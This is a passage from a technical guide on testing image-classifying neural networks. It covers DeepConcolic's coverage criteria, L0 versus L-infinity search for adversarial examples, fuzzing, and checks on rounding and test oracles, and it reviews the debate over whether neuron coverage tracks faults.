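| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic covered more neurons than DeepXplore in every setting, though on CIFAR-10 its L-infinity version was less than two percentage points ahead of DeepXplore's best mode. DeepXplore finished in seconds. Sun and colleagues point out that other tools need a sizeable set of starting images, so a comparison that starts from one image favours DeepConcolic. The comparison doesn't show what DeepXplore could cover with more images and a few more minutes.

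The linear programme left about 15% of the CIFAR-10 neurons uncovered, while the global optimiser left 1.4%, so most of the neurons that the linear programme missed can switch on. The fixed activation pattern is a likely reason for the misses, as with neuron 3, but the time limit may also have contributed.

### How many tests were adversarial

For sign-sign and boundary coverage, Sun and colleagues started with 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons. They counted a test as adversarial if its label was wrong and it lay within 0.3 of a correctly labelled image under L-infinity, or within 100 pixels under L0. These are the shares they found:

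| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | dropped | dropped |

For neuron coverage, the better distance depends on the network. L-infinity gave 26 times the share that L0 did on MNIST, while L0 gave seven times the share that L-infinity did on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues conclude that designers of coverage criteria should examine them under several distances.

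The neuron coverage runs also found adversarial examples at the smallest possible distance (one brightness level or one pixel), on both datasets.

A more demanding criterion didn't produce more failures on MNIST. One sign-sign test in 5,000 was adversarial, compared with 7% to 19% of the pairs in the earlier linear programming experiments. The earlier work deliberately allowed larger changes, which may explain part of the difference, and it used different networks.

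Sun and colleagues dropped sign-sign coverage under L0 because the global optimiser took too long. Few pixel changes are likely to satisfy all of that criterion's conditions at once. The printed objective also mistakenly compares the other neurons in neuron i's layer with neuron i's old state instead of their own old states.

### Searching for a steep pair of inputs

DeepConcolic can also test whether a proposed Lipschitz constant c is too low. It searches near a given image for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs. Finding one such pair proves that c is invalid, which makes any lower bound calculated from c unsafe. If c is valid, the search fails because no such pair exists.

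Neither the linear programme nor L0-TRE's optimiser does this search. DeepConcolic uses *compass search*, which tries steps up and down in each input value, keeps those that improve the result, and shortens the step when none do. It works in three stages:

1. Keep the original image fixed and look nearby for the input whose output differs most from the image's.
2. Keep that input fixed and look for a second one whose output differs most from the first's.
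3. Alternate between the two until the ratio stops improving.

At every step the search calculates the ratio for the current pair, and it stops early if this exceeds c.

This directed search reached a ratio of 10.38 around one MNIST image, while random pairs reached 3.23. Most of its pairs had ratios between 3.5 and 10. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, with constants from 0.01 to 20, and the search clearly beat random pairs on both datasets.

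The true constant near that image may still be well above 10.38, because each stage maximises the difference in outputs and not the ratio. In the example network, with changes of up to 0.3, stage 1 does best by moving from the seed to (0.3, 0.5), which raises score B from 0.3 to 1.7, a ratio of 1.4 / 0.3 = 4.67. Stage 2 might then find (0.3, 0.2), where score B is zero and the ratio is 1.7 / 0.3 = 5.67. But the pair (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5) has a ratio of 1.4 / 0.1 = 14. The search will miss this pair unless it passes through (0.4, 0.4) on the way, because other pairs have a larger difference in score.

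The printed definition also needs correcting, because it measures the change in the input layer's values, which would make every ratio exactly 1. The experiments must have used a later layer, presumably the output.

### L0-TRE's claim of higher coverage

Ruan and colleagues report that L0-TRE, their tool for finding the fewest changed pixels, achieves much higher neuron coverage than DeepConcolic. Their table gives only DeepConcolic's L-infinity results. Adding its L0 results changes the picture:

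| Dataset | L0-TRE | DeepConcolic, L0 | DeepConcolic, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.95% | 95.91% | 97.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 84.98% |

On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE's lead of nearly 14 points disappears. The two L0 figures agree to the second decimal place, probably because DeepConcolic adopted L0-TRE's optimiser for its own L0 searches, the two papers have the same six authors, and both set a limit of 100 pixels. The figures may come from the same runs. For CIFAR-10, then, the table shows only that the L0 optimiser covered more neurons than the linear programme did.

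On MNIST, L0-TRE is three points ahead of DeepConcolic's L0 version. Since the optimiser is the same, the difference probably comes from something else, such as the starting images or the time allowed.

Ruan and colleagues also found that tests with only three changed pixels were enough for more than 90% coverage on both datasets. This is possible because a pixel may change by its full range, which has a large effect on every neuron connected to it.

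### The tool in 2021

By 2021, DeepConcolic had a gradient-based search for sign-sign coverage as well as the linear programme and the pixel optimiser. It also had an experimental *fuzzer*, which changes inputs at random and runs the network on the results. In their tutorial, Berthier and colleagues explain that the user chooses a distance and a coverage criterion, and the tool then selects the search method.

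The default settings often keep the linear programme from returning the nearest input. DeepConcolic draws a random minimum distance, between 1/255 and about 0.104, each time it builds a programme, to spread the tests over more of the input space. A tester who wants the nearest input can set both parameters for this minimum to zero.

Berthier and colleagues ran both solvers on a convolutional classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The L0 run covered all three ReLU layers, but they limited the L-infinity run to the first layer to keep the running time reasonable with the default solver.

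| | L0 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 100 | 10 |
| Time | under 1 minute | under 15 minutes |
| Neuron coverage at the start | 36.49% | 37.49% |
| Neuron coverage at the end | 56.94% | 37.84% |
| New tests | 92 | 10 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 0 |

These percentages are equivalent to 5,504 newly covered neurons for L0, or about 60 per test, and 75 for L-infinity, or 7.5 per test. At 90 seconds per test, the linear programme would take almost two days to cover the rest of the first layer, even if later tests covered new neurons at the same rate as the first ten. A faster solver would shorten that time, but the pixel optimiser is the better choice for raising neuron coverage on this network.

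Sign-sign coverage was slower still. Even with CPLEX, ten iterations took up to 15 minutes, produced three tests and covered 0.003% of the requirements. The linear programmes typically had more than 100,000 constraints. The gradient-based search covered 1.37% in about 12 minutes, but it uses a looser criterion that lets several neurons in the earlier layer switch at once, up to 10% of them in this run.

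In another of their examples, a single input gave a misleading neuron coverage of 99.4%. The network identifies six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensor data. Most of its layers include the ReLU, and the tool read the values after the ReLU had been applied. Those values are never negative, so the tool counted every neuron in those layers as on. The tester should check that the tool reads u, not v.

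Only neurons in the output layer remained uncovered. The L0 run covered its three remaining neurons in three iterations. The L-infinity run, which started from a different input, produced no tests in 100 iterations because every linear programme was infeasible. Berthier and colleagues take this to mean that no suitable test exists within the allowed distance, but the infeasible programmes rule out only inputs that share the seed's activation pattern.

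### Covering hidden features

Neuron coverage treats every neuron as a separate target, even when many respond to the same thing. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution*, Berthier and colleagues therefore target a few hidden features per layer. They find these features with a standard statistical method, such as principal component analysis, which chooses the combinations of neurons that capture the most variation in the training data. Their tool divides each feature's range into intervals and records how often test inputs fall into each one.

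*Feature coverage* is the share of intervals that the suite reaches often enough. *Feature-dependence coverage* is based on which combinations of intervals in the previous layer occur together with each interval of a feature. A *Bayesian network*, a graph with a table of probabilities at each node, stores these frequencies. Its tables grow exponentially with the number of features per layer, so the method is practical only if that number is small.

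A feature is linear in the neurons' values, so the linear programme can aim for a particular interval with two extra inequalities. Berthier and colleagues tried this on the Fashion-MNIST classifier with three features for each of three layers and five intervals per feature, 45 intervals in all. A starting set of 100 images already covered 39 of them. Ten iterations gave these results:

| Solver | New tests | Adversarial examples | Intervals covered |
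|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme, L-infinity | 5 | 0 | 39 |
| Pixel optimiser, L0 | 4 | 1 | 43 |

All five tests from the linear programme missed their target intervals. Berthier and colleagues explain that the linear encoding and the features are both approximations, so a solution of the programme may not reach the interval when the network runs on it. The tool kept the tests because they tended to be closer to the target than the inputs they came from.

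Using fewer targets shortens the search, but the three features captured only 17% of the variation in the first layer, 19% in the second and 47% in the third. A suite that covered all 45 intervals could still leave most of the first two layers' behaviour untested.

### Fuzzing in batches

Fuzzers don't use solvers. A typical fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, changes it slightly and runs the network on the result. If the new input activates a neuron that no earlier input did, or breaks a stated rule, such as that the label must stay the same, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and is more likely to pick it again. The changes can be random or follow the gradient towards a wrong label, as in PGD.

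Most fuzzers process one input at a time, although a graphics processor can run a network on many inputs at once. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) applies every step of the fuzzing loop to a whole batch. Each item in the batch has its own starting input, legal range and rule, so one run can test many images.

The fuzzer also scales each change to the input value's legal range. If one value can vary by 0.2 and another by 0.02, a single step size of 10% of the average range would be 0.011, more than half of the second value's range. Separate step sizes of 0.02 and 0.002 let the fuzzer explore both ranges evenly. This matters most for data such as sensor readings, whose values can have very different ranges. For an image with the same L-infinity limit on every pixel, single and separate step sizes are nearly the same.

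Zhang and Sui tested the fuzzer on six networks for traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with more than 400 combinations of input range and rule. The batch version processed up to 40 times as many inputs per second as their one-at-a-time version and found four times as many violations in the same total time. The one-at-a-time version needs 60 seconds for each combination, while the batch version handles a whole batch in 60 seconds. The difference is therefore probably due to speed, and the slower version might find many of the same violations if it had time to try every combination.

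Zhang and Sui don't compare their fuzzer with a solver, and DeepConcolic's timings come from older hardware and smaller networks, so the difference in running time is hard to measure. The fuzzer is probably much faster, since it can test a whole batch of images in less time than DeepConcolic's linear programme took to produce one Fashion-MNIST test. But its results are weaker, because it accepts any violation inside the legal range without looking for the nearest, and when it finds none, some may still exist.

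The methods that need less computation can therefore activate most of the neurons. A tester can first run the network on ordinary images, then use a fuzzer or the pixel optimiser, and save the linear programme for the neurons that are still inactive. Berthier and colleagues planned to alternate the fuzzer with the solvers inside DeepConcolic, but had not built this by 2021.

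## Choosing between L-infinity and L0

DeepConcolic's results don't settle which distance to use. For neuron coverage, L-infinity gave the larger share of adversarial examples on MNIST, but L0 did on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues reported "no conclusion on the best distance metric" in 2018. The choice depends mainly on which fault the tester is worried about, but also on the size of the network and the number of values that may change.

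### The shape of the search space

The legal inputs within a given L-infinity distance of the seed form a box. For the example's seed (0.6, 0.2) and a distance of 0.25, x1 can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85 and x2 anywhere from 0 to 0.45. A box is convex, and a few inequalities per input value define it.

The inputs within an L0 distance of 1 of the seed form a cross made up of the lines x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2. The points (0.6, 1) and (0, 0.2) are on the cross, but their midpoint (0.3, 0.6) differs from the seed in two values, so the set is not convex. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) cites this as a reason it is harder to train networks to resist changes bounded in L0 distance.

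With more inputs, the L0 ball of radius t has one flat slice for each choice of t inputs, and all the slices meet at the seed. A 28 × 28 image has 784 slices at t = 1 and 306,936 at t = 2. Each slice is convex on its own, so CoVerD can check its blocks of pixels with an ordinary L-infinity verifier.

Limiting one distance does not usefully limit the other, since a single pixel can change from black to white and every pixel can change by one brightness level.

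Measured by L2 (straight-line) distance, changing one pixel completely can move an image about as far from the seed as changing every pixel slightly. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the standard inequality that the L2 distance is at most √n times the L-infinity distance, where n is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8 levels (8/255) gives an L2 distance of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of √3, or 1.73.

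L0 also produces more ties, since its distances are whole numbers. L-infinity answers can tie as well, because a value with no effect on the target can change by any amount up to the distance d. As with L0, a second programme can break the tie. For L-infinity, it keeps d fixed and minimises the sum of the changes.

### How the computation grows

The linear programme for L-infinity grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, whereas an L0 search over sets of t inputs has on the order of nᵗ sets to consider, according to Ruan and colleagues. If an image's width and height double, the linear programme has 4 times as many pixel constraints, while the L0 search has about 16 times as many pairs of pixels to consider, or about 64 times as many sets of three.

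An exact L-infinity search is harder to scale to large networks than L0-TRE. L0 is therefore practical for changing a few input dimensions of a large network, and L-infinity for slightly changing every input dimension of a smaller one.

Ruan and colleagues argue that other norms are more common than L0 mainly because gradient methods can't optimise a plain count of changes.

### Matching the distance to the fault

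L-infinity suits faults that change many values slightly, such as sensor noise, rounding and small shifts in exposure. L0 is unsuitable for these faults because two photographs of the same scene from the same camera can look identical but differ slightly in nearly every pixel, which puts their L0 distance close to the maximum.

L0 suits faults that change a few values by any amount, such as dead pixels or mistyped entries in a table. Knowing how a fault behaves can also make the search much smaller. If a faulty pixel is always black or always white, a tester can get an exact result without a solver by running the network on every single-pixel or two-pixel fault. For a 28 × 28 image, this takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 runs for single pixels and about 1.2 million for pairs.

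An object that covers part of the image also changes a limited number of pixels, but they are all next to each other. A plain L0 search would consider about 10⁴⁷ sets of 25 pixels and probably return scattered pixels. A 5 × 5 patch has only 576 possible positions, so the tester should search those instead. If the patch can show anything, the tester can check each position with one query to an L-infinity verifier, letting those 25 pixels take any value.

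Neither L-infinity nor L0 suits shifts and rotations, because a slight movement of the image can produce a large distance under both. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows an image of a dog that a network labels as a cat after it moves slightly. The two versions look alike, but in this example and a similar one, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed (L0) and the largest change was at least 0.87 (L-infinity). A tester who cares about camera position should generate the shifts and rotations directly.

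Outside images, neither distance has an obvious perceptual meaning. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) points out that a norm is then a somewhat arbitrary limit on what an attacker can do, and must be justified for each domain. For network-traffic data, the paper adds constraints based on the values seen in each class, such as typical packet rates. These constraints work with either distance, and without them a solver may return a record that could never occur.

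### Scaling and counting

L-infinity distance depends on how each value is scaled. Suppose a lender's table has incomes from £0 to £200,000 and ages from 20 to 100, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.05 then allows a change of £10,000 in income and 4 years in age. If the lender raises the top of the income scale to £1,000,000 to fit one rich customer, the same distance allows a change of £50,000 in income.

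A tester can avoid this by choosing a tolerance r_i for each value, such as £5,000 or 2 years, and using the constraints

x_i − s_i ≤ r_i·d and s_i − x_i ≤ r_i·d

A distance of 1 then means that no value has moved by more than its tolerance. The tolerances are constants, so the programme is still linear.

L0 depends on how the data is stored, though not on its scale. Papers on colour images don't always make clear whether they count pixels or channels. Zhong and colleagues give the usual L0 limit for CIFAR-10 training as 360, which means 120 pixels. Sharif and colleagues define L0 as the number of pixels that differ, but their maximum of 3,072 for a 32 × 32 image counts the channels separately.

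L0 can also count one change as several in tabular data. If a "region" field is stored as five columns, with a 1 in the column for the customer's region, moving the customer to another region changes two columns. Correcting an income also changes two columns if the table stores both monthly and annual income. As with colour channels, the remedy is to use one 0/1 variable for each group of columns that belong together.

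### What people notice under L0

Ruan and colleagues defend L0 partly on perceptual grounds. They cite a study of 349 people and conclude that nearly all of them could recognise images with fewer than 5.61% of their pixels changed, and that 90% could do so below 14.29%. They convert the 14.29% threshold to 112 pixels for MNIST and 146 for CIFAR-10.

The study is in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), the paper by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues that introduced the JSMA attack. Its participants saw only MNIST digits, so the figures for CIFAR-10 photographs are a guess. Participants correctly classified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of the pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. The 90% is therefore a share of images, not of people. A threshold of 5.61% does not appear in the written results.

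Sharif and colleagues show that a small number of changed pixels doesn't guarantee that people will see the same digit. They gave one group of participants unaltered images, another group adversarial examples from an automatic attack, and a third group images altered to mislead people as well as the network. These are the shares that participants classified correctly:

| Images and distance | Unaltered | Automatic attack | Altered to mislead people |
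|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 of 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the 3% result, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35. That is below both of the thresholds that Ruan and colleagues cite. The 97% result came from JSMA, which changed slightly more pixels. What people see therefore depends on which pixels change as well as how many. An automatic search seems to hit the misleading ones rarely, but a tester can't rule it out from the count alone. (The two rows don't show which distance is safer, since the datasets differ and only the L0 study used hand-edited images.)

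Real digits of different classes can also be close under L0. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives a 3 and a 7 from MNIST that differ in only 63 pixels, although their L-infinity distance is 1.0, the maximum. DeepConcolic accepted L0 tests with up to 100 changed pixels, enough to turn that 3 into that 7, but its L-infinity limit of 0.3 would have excluded the pair. L-infinity is therefore the safer distance for MNIST if the tester assumes the label stays the same, although Goodfellow notes that L0 can do better in other cases.

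A change can also be visible without changing what people would call the digit. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) asked people to identify the label a network gave to digits like those JSMA produces, and 89% of participants did better than chance.

### What people notice under L-infinity

Studies of L-infinity mostly measure whether people can tell that an image has been altered, which is a stricter test than whether they can still name what it shows. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants viewed 50 images, half of them altered. They identified 42% of the altered images when the L-infinity limit was 16 brightness levels and 27.4% when it was 8.

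The same paper compared four attacks at the L-infinity limit of 16. Ten participants, who knew that half of the images were altered, flagged 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from the other two. Attacks with the same L-infinity limit can therefore differ a lot in how visible their changes are.

Computed measures of visual difference give similar results. LPIPS is a learned measure that is lower when two images look more alike. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for limits of 8, 16 and 32 levels, and describes only the first as low distortion. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured 0.067 at 8 levels, slightly below the 0.074 for a harmless change, cropping two pixels and resizing the image.

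*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compared the two distances directly by having six US election-security experts review physical adversarial examples and vote on which levels were imperceptible. They accepted 16 levels for L-infinity but k = 1 for L0, where k controls how many pixels change. Six people are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the expectation that a pixel of the wrong colour stands out.

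A limit of 8 levels is therefore a reasonable starting point for photographs under L-infinity. L0 has no equivalent number of pixels, so the tester should look at the images.

### Limiting both the number and the size of changes

A tester can also limit both distances at once, allowing only a few changes, each of limited size. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) argues for this on the grounds that L0 attacks make large, visible changes, while L2 and L-infinity attacks, which spread tiny changes over every pixel, are easier to defend against.

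The integer programme needs no new ideas. It keeps the 0/1 variable b_i for each input and adds the L-infinity constraints. If the tester has chosen the largest allowed change d in advance, one pair of constraints does both jobs:

x_i − s_i ≤ d·b_i and s_i − x_i ≤ d·b_i

The solver can then minimise the number of changes, or the tester can fix that number and minimise d. The smallest change that alters the example network's label is 0.4375 to one value or 0.25 to both, so the label stays the same if the tester allows a change of at most 0.3 to only one value.

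Two loose limits can together be a tight one. For the earlier neuron with u = −1 on an all-black image, and 784 weights that are half 0.05 and half −0.05, these are the largest possible increases in u:

| Limit | Largest increase in u |
|---|---|
| At most 100 pixels change | 100 × 0.05 = 5 |
| No pixel changes by more than 0.1 | 392 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.96 |
| Both | 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 |

Only the combined limit keeps the neuron off and therefore stable.

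Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) is the best-known case of a gradient search under both limits. Their method, PGD₀, takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves back to the nearest input with at most k changed pixels. For a greyscale image, this means keeping the k largest changes and undoing the rest. The combined version also reduces any remaining change that exceeds the L-infinity limit to that limit. With k = 2 and a limit of 0.25, changes of 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.05 become 0.25, −0.25, 0 and 0. Another version uses a σ-map, which gives each pixel its own limit, set higher where the neighbouring pixels already vary. The changes then fall in textured areas, where they are harder to see.

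Some evidence suggests that limiting the size of each change helps. When Papernot and colleagues limited each change to 0.7 instead of allowing the full range, people classified the altered digits about as well as the originals. The election experts accepted a limit of 64 levels per value for the combined attack, four times the limit they accepted for L-infinity alone.

PGD₀ is out of date as a way of finding failures, though. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the plain L0 version of PGD₀ on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L-infinity or L2 changes. With a budget of 20 pixels, PGD₀ left 15% to 30% of the images correctly classified, while the paper's own attack left 3% to 12%. A tester could instead use a newer attack and add a limit on the size of each change.

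### Whether robustness carries over

If a network resists small L-infinity changes, a tester might hope to skip the L0 tests. The results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggest otherwise. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images that networks still classified correctly after the paper's attack and three others had each tried to change the label:

| Training | Pixels that could change | Accuracy left |
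|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.1% |
| Against L-infinity changes (5 networks) | 20 | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| Against L2 changes (4 networks) | 20 | 3.9% to 11.1% |
| Against L0 changes (2 networks) | 20 | 31.9% and 56.3% |

Training against L-infinity changes seems to help a little, since those networks did better with 20 pixels changed than the ordinary one did with 10. But it helps far less than training against L0 changes. The figures for the L0-trained networks may be somewhat too high, because the attacks on them rely on misleading gradients and a better attack might find more label changes.

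On ImageNet, training against L-infinity changes also helped only slightly against L0 changes. When 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels could change, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 2.0% accuracy, and two versions trained against L-infinity changes kept 6.1% each.

The geometry helps to explain this. Suppose the lead of the correct label is a linear function of an image's 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8 levels can reduce the lead by at most 8/255 times the sum of all the absolute slopes. Changing 20 pixels can reduce it by at most the sum of the slopes for those pixels' 60 values. Two networks can have the same total slope and behave very differently:

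| Slopes | Largest reduction, 8 levels everywhere | Largest reduction, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every value | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 0.512 for the 60 values of 20 pixels, 0 elsewhere | 0.96 | 30.7 |

If the lead is 1, both networks resist the L-infinity change, but only the first resists the change to 20 pixels. L-infinity training reduces the total slope but can leave a few steep slopes in place.

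Robustness to L0 changes needn't carry over to L-infinity changes either. If the lead is 0.8, the first network resists any change to 20 pixels but not a change of 8 levels to every pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* doesn't test its L0-trained networks against L-infinity changes, so it's unclear how often this happens in practice.

Robustness under one norm also doesn't guarantee robustness to changes that neither norm covers. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained against L-infinity changes are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, and argues that any single, simply defined type of change is probably not enough.

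Retraining a network on L0 tests takes more computation than retraining it on L-infinity tests. Zhong and colleagues report that when each training step used one gradient step instead of 20 to find the pixels to change, accuracy under a 20-pixel attack fell from 36.2% to zero with one training method and from 61.7% to 31.0% with another. The single step tends to pick the wrong pixels, and adjusting the size of the changes doesn't fix that. Zhong and colleagues narrow the gap by smoothing the training objective.

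### A guide by data and fault

A tester with no particular fault in mind should run both searches, since neither can stand in for the other. Otherwise, the fault usually decides:

| Data | Fault of concern | Distance | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Noise, rounding, slight exposure changes | L-infinity | Linear programme, or an exact verifier on a small network |
| Images | Dead or stuck pixels | L0, counting pixels | Every case for one or two pixels, then L0-TRE or a gradient search |
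| Images | Dirt, stickers or objects in the way | L0, adjacent pixels only | Every position of the patch |
| Images | A few faint marks | L0 and L-infinity together | Integer programme, or a gradient search with both limits |
| Images | Shifts and rotations | Neither | Direct generation of the moved images |
| Sensor readings | Drift in many channels | L-infinity, with a tolerance for each channel | Linear programme |
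| Tables | Mistyped or falsified entries | L0, counting fields | Integer programme with the table's own rules as constraints |

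## Checking that a generated input is a real and useful test

A solver works on equations that describe the network, and its answer is a list of decimal numbers. The tester needs something more: an input that the real network can receive and that reveals something about its behaviour. Each answer should therefore go through four checks:

1. Run the solver's answer through the network itself.
2. Round it to legal values and run it again.
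3. Confirm that it is close enough to an input whose label is known.
4. Compare its label with the label of that known input.

### Running the answer through the network

The exact search found that (0.35, 0.45) is the input labelled B that is closest to the example's seed. Scores A and B are both exactly 1 there, so a tiny numerical error can decide the label.

The solver's tolerance is one source of error. A solver that accepts violations of up to 10⁻⁶ may return an input that the network labels A because score B is 0.999999. Solvers for integer programmes also let a 0/1 variable differ slightly from a whole number, often by up to about 10⁻⁵. Loose bounds magnify this error. The constraint v2 ≤ h·a2 should keep v2 at zero when neuron 2 is off, but if a2 is 0.00001, v2 can be as high as 0.00001·h. With h = 1, this adds at most 0.00007 to score B. With a loose bound of h = 1,000, it adds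 up to 0.07, so the solver may report a label change when the network's real score B is only 0.93.

Floating-point arithmetic is another source. Computers store most decimals approximately, to about 16 significant digits in 64-bit arithmetic and about 7 in 32-bit. Solvers usually work in 64 bits, while many networks run in 32 bits or fewer. This is enough to change the result at (0.35, 0.45):

| Arithmetic | Score B | Label |
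|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | tie |
| 64-bit | 1.0000000000000002 | B |
| 32-bit | 0.9999999 | A |

In a large network, rounding errors build up over thousands of additions, and the total can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. The tester should therefore check the input with the same software, hardware and number format as the finished product. If the label no longer changes, the tester can solve again with a larger margin.

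Rounding error can also invalidate proofs. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic may prove that no input within some distance of the seed changes the label, even though the running network changes its label for an input just inside that distance. The tester can guard against this by requiring proof that, throughout that distance, the score of the seed's label exceeds every other label's score by more than the largest possible rounding error.

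### Rounding to legal values

On the 0 to 255 scale, (0.35, 0.45) is (89.25, 114.75). Rounding to the nearest whole level gives (89, 115), where score B is 1.014 and the label is B. But many programming languages drop the fraction when they convert a decimal to a whole number. That gives (89, 114), where score B is 0.982 and the label is A again.

Rounding each value away from the seed is often safer than rounding to the nearest level. The first linear programme's answer, (0.95, 0.55), no longer changed the label when rounded to (242, 140), but rounding away from the seed gives (243, 141), which has label B. This adds less than one level to the distance. It can fail if some of the changes move the scores away from the target label, so the tester still has to run the network on the result. The score margin of Bastani and colleagues deals with the same problem during the solver's search.

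Rounding also changes the distance. The seed is (153, 51) in brightness levels, so (89, 115) is 64 levels away, or 0.251 instead of 0.25. In this case no stored image with label B is closer, because the exact minimum of 0.25 is 63.75 levels and stored images differ by whole levels.

Rounding pixel values to the nearest level removes any change smaller than half a level, so under L0 the tester should recount the changed values after rounding. JPEG compression also alters pixel values, so the tester should save the image in a lossless format, load it with the network's usual code and run the network on the loaded image.

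### The validity rule and the oracle

The next two checks concern the correct label and come from DeepConcolic. Sun and colleagues call a test *valid* if it lies within distance b of an input with a known label. A valid test passes their *robustness oracle* if the network gives it the same label as the nearest such input.

The oracle as printed uses the network's own label for the nearest input. If the network misclassifies that input, a generated input that the network labels correctly fails the test, and one that repeats the mistake passes. The tester should therefore remove misclassified inputs from the labelled set before starting.

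The nearest labelled input may not be the seed. Suppose the labelled set also contains (0.3, 0.6), with label B. The rounded test (89, 115) is 0.251 from the seed but 0.149 from this input, so the expected label is B and the test passes. If the set contained only the seed, the same test would count as an adversarial example.

This case also shows that a limit of b = 0.3 can be too large. The test is within 0.3 of both labelled inputs, so if every input within b of a labelled input has the same label as it, the test's correct label must be both A and B. To avoid such contradictions, b must be less than half the smallest distance between two labelled inputs with different labels. Here that distance is 0.4, so b must be below 0.2.

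A tester can calculate this ceiling for any labelled dataset. Goodfellow's 3 and 7 from MNIST differ in 63 pixels, so b can be at most 31 pixels under L0, far below the 100 that DeepConcolic allowed. Even a limit below the ceiling may be too high, because people can see a different digit after a few well-chosen changes.

If b is too large, the true class may change within it, and the oracle then gives the wrong result whether or not the network notices:

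| True class | Network's label | Oracle's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | Pass | Pass |
| Same as before | Different | Fail | Fail |
| Different | Changes to the new class | Fail | Pass |
| Different | Same as before | Pass | Fail |

Testers tend to review only the failures, so they can easily miss the case in the last row. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe an extreme example. DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, had turned many driving scenes completely white, but the images kept their original labels. Nobody could work out a steering angle from a white image, so matching the old label doesn't show that the network is right. A person should look at a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

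The number of failures also depends on the distance limit, b. On MNIST under L-infinity, the closest adversarial example that Sun and colleagues found with sign-sign coverage was 0.1215 from a labelled image. If they had set b to 0.1 instead of 0.3, they would have reported none. With boundary coverage, the closest was at 0.0806, so they would still have reported at least one. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the limit is reported, preferably with the distance of each failure.

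### Does neuron coverage track faults?

Most of DeepConcolic's tests passed the first three checks without exposing a mistake. The usual argument for keeping such tests is that they raise coverage, which Sun and colleagues describe as a proxy for confidence in the network's safety. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether coverage is a good proxy for this.

*DeepXplore* (2017) first made the case for neuron coverage by comparing it with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network because almost any input runs the same lines. Neuron coverage is much harder to satisfy. When a neuron counted as covered only if its output exceeded 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three classifiers. This difficulty doesn't show that neuron coverage is good at finding faults.

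Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the apparent link between coverage and faults probably arose because earlier tools were looking for adversarial examples. Coverage criteria divide the network's possible internal states into many small parts. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout this space, while natural inputs were very sparse. If failures are almost everywhere, reaching a new part of the space doesn't explain why a test finds one.

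Li and colleagues also tested natural inputs and, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), found no correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its inputs the network misclassified.

The criticism applies less directly to DeepConcolic, which doesn't use labels in its search. But Sun and colleagues don't show that coverage was responsible for the failures they found, either. Their experiments don't compare the failure rate with that of a fair control, which would make changes of the same size but target neurons that the suite already covers.

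*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) replies directly, claiming that its results "clearly falsify" the finding on natural inputs. However, it measures something different, namely which combinations of values appear in one set of natural inputs but not in another. It also concedes that the criticism may be true of DeepGauge, the tool that introduced boundary coverage. The reply therefore supports comparing datasets more than it supports neuron coverage.

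### What happened when researchers forced coverage up

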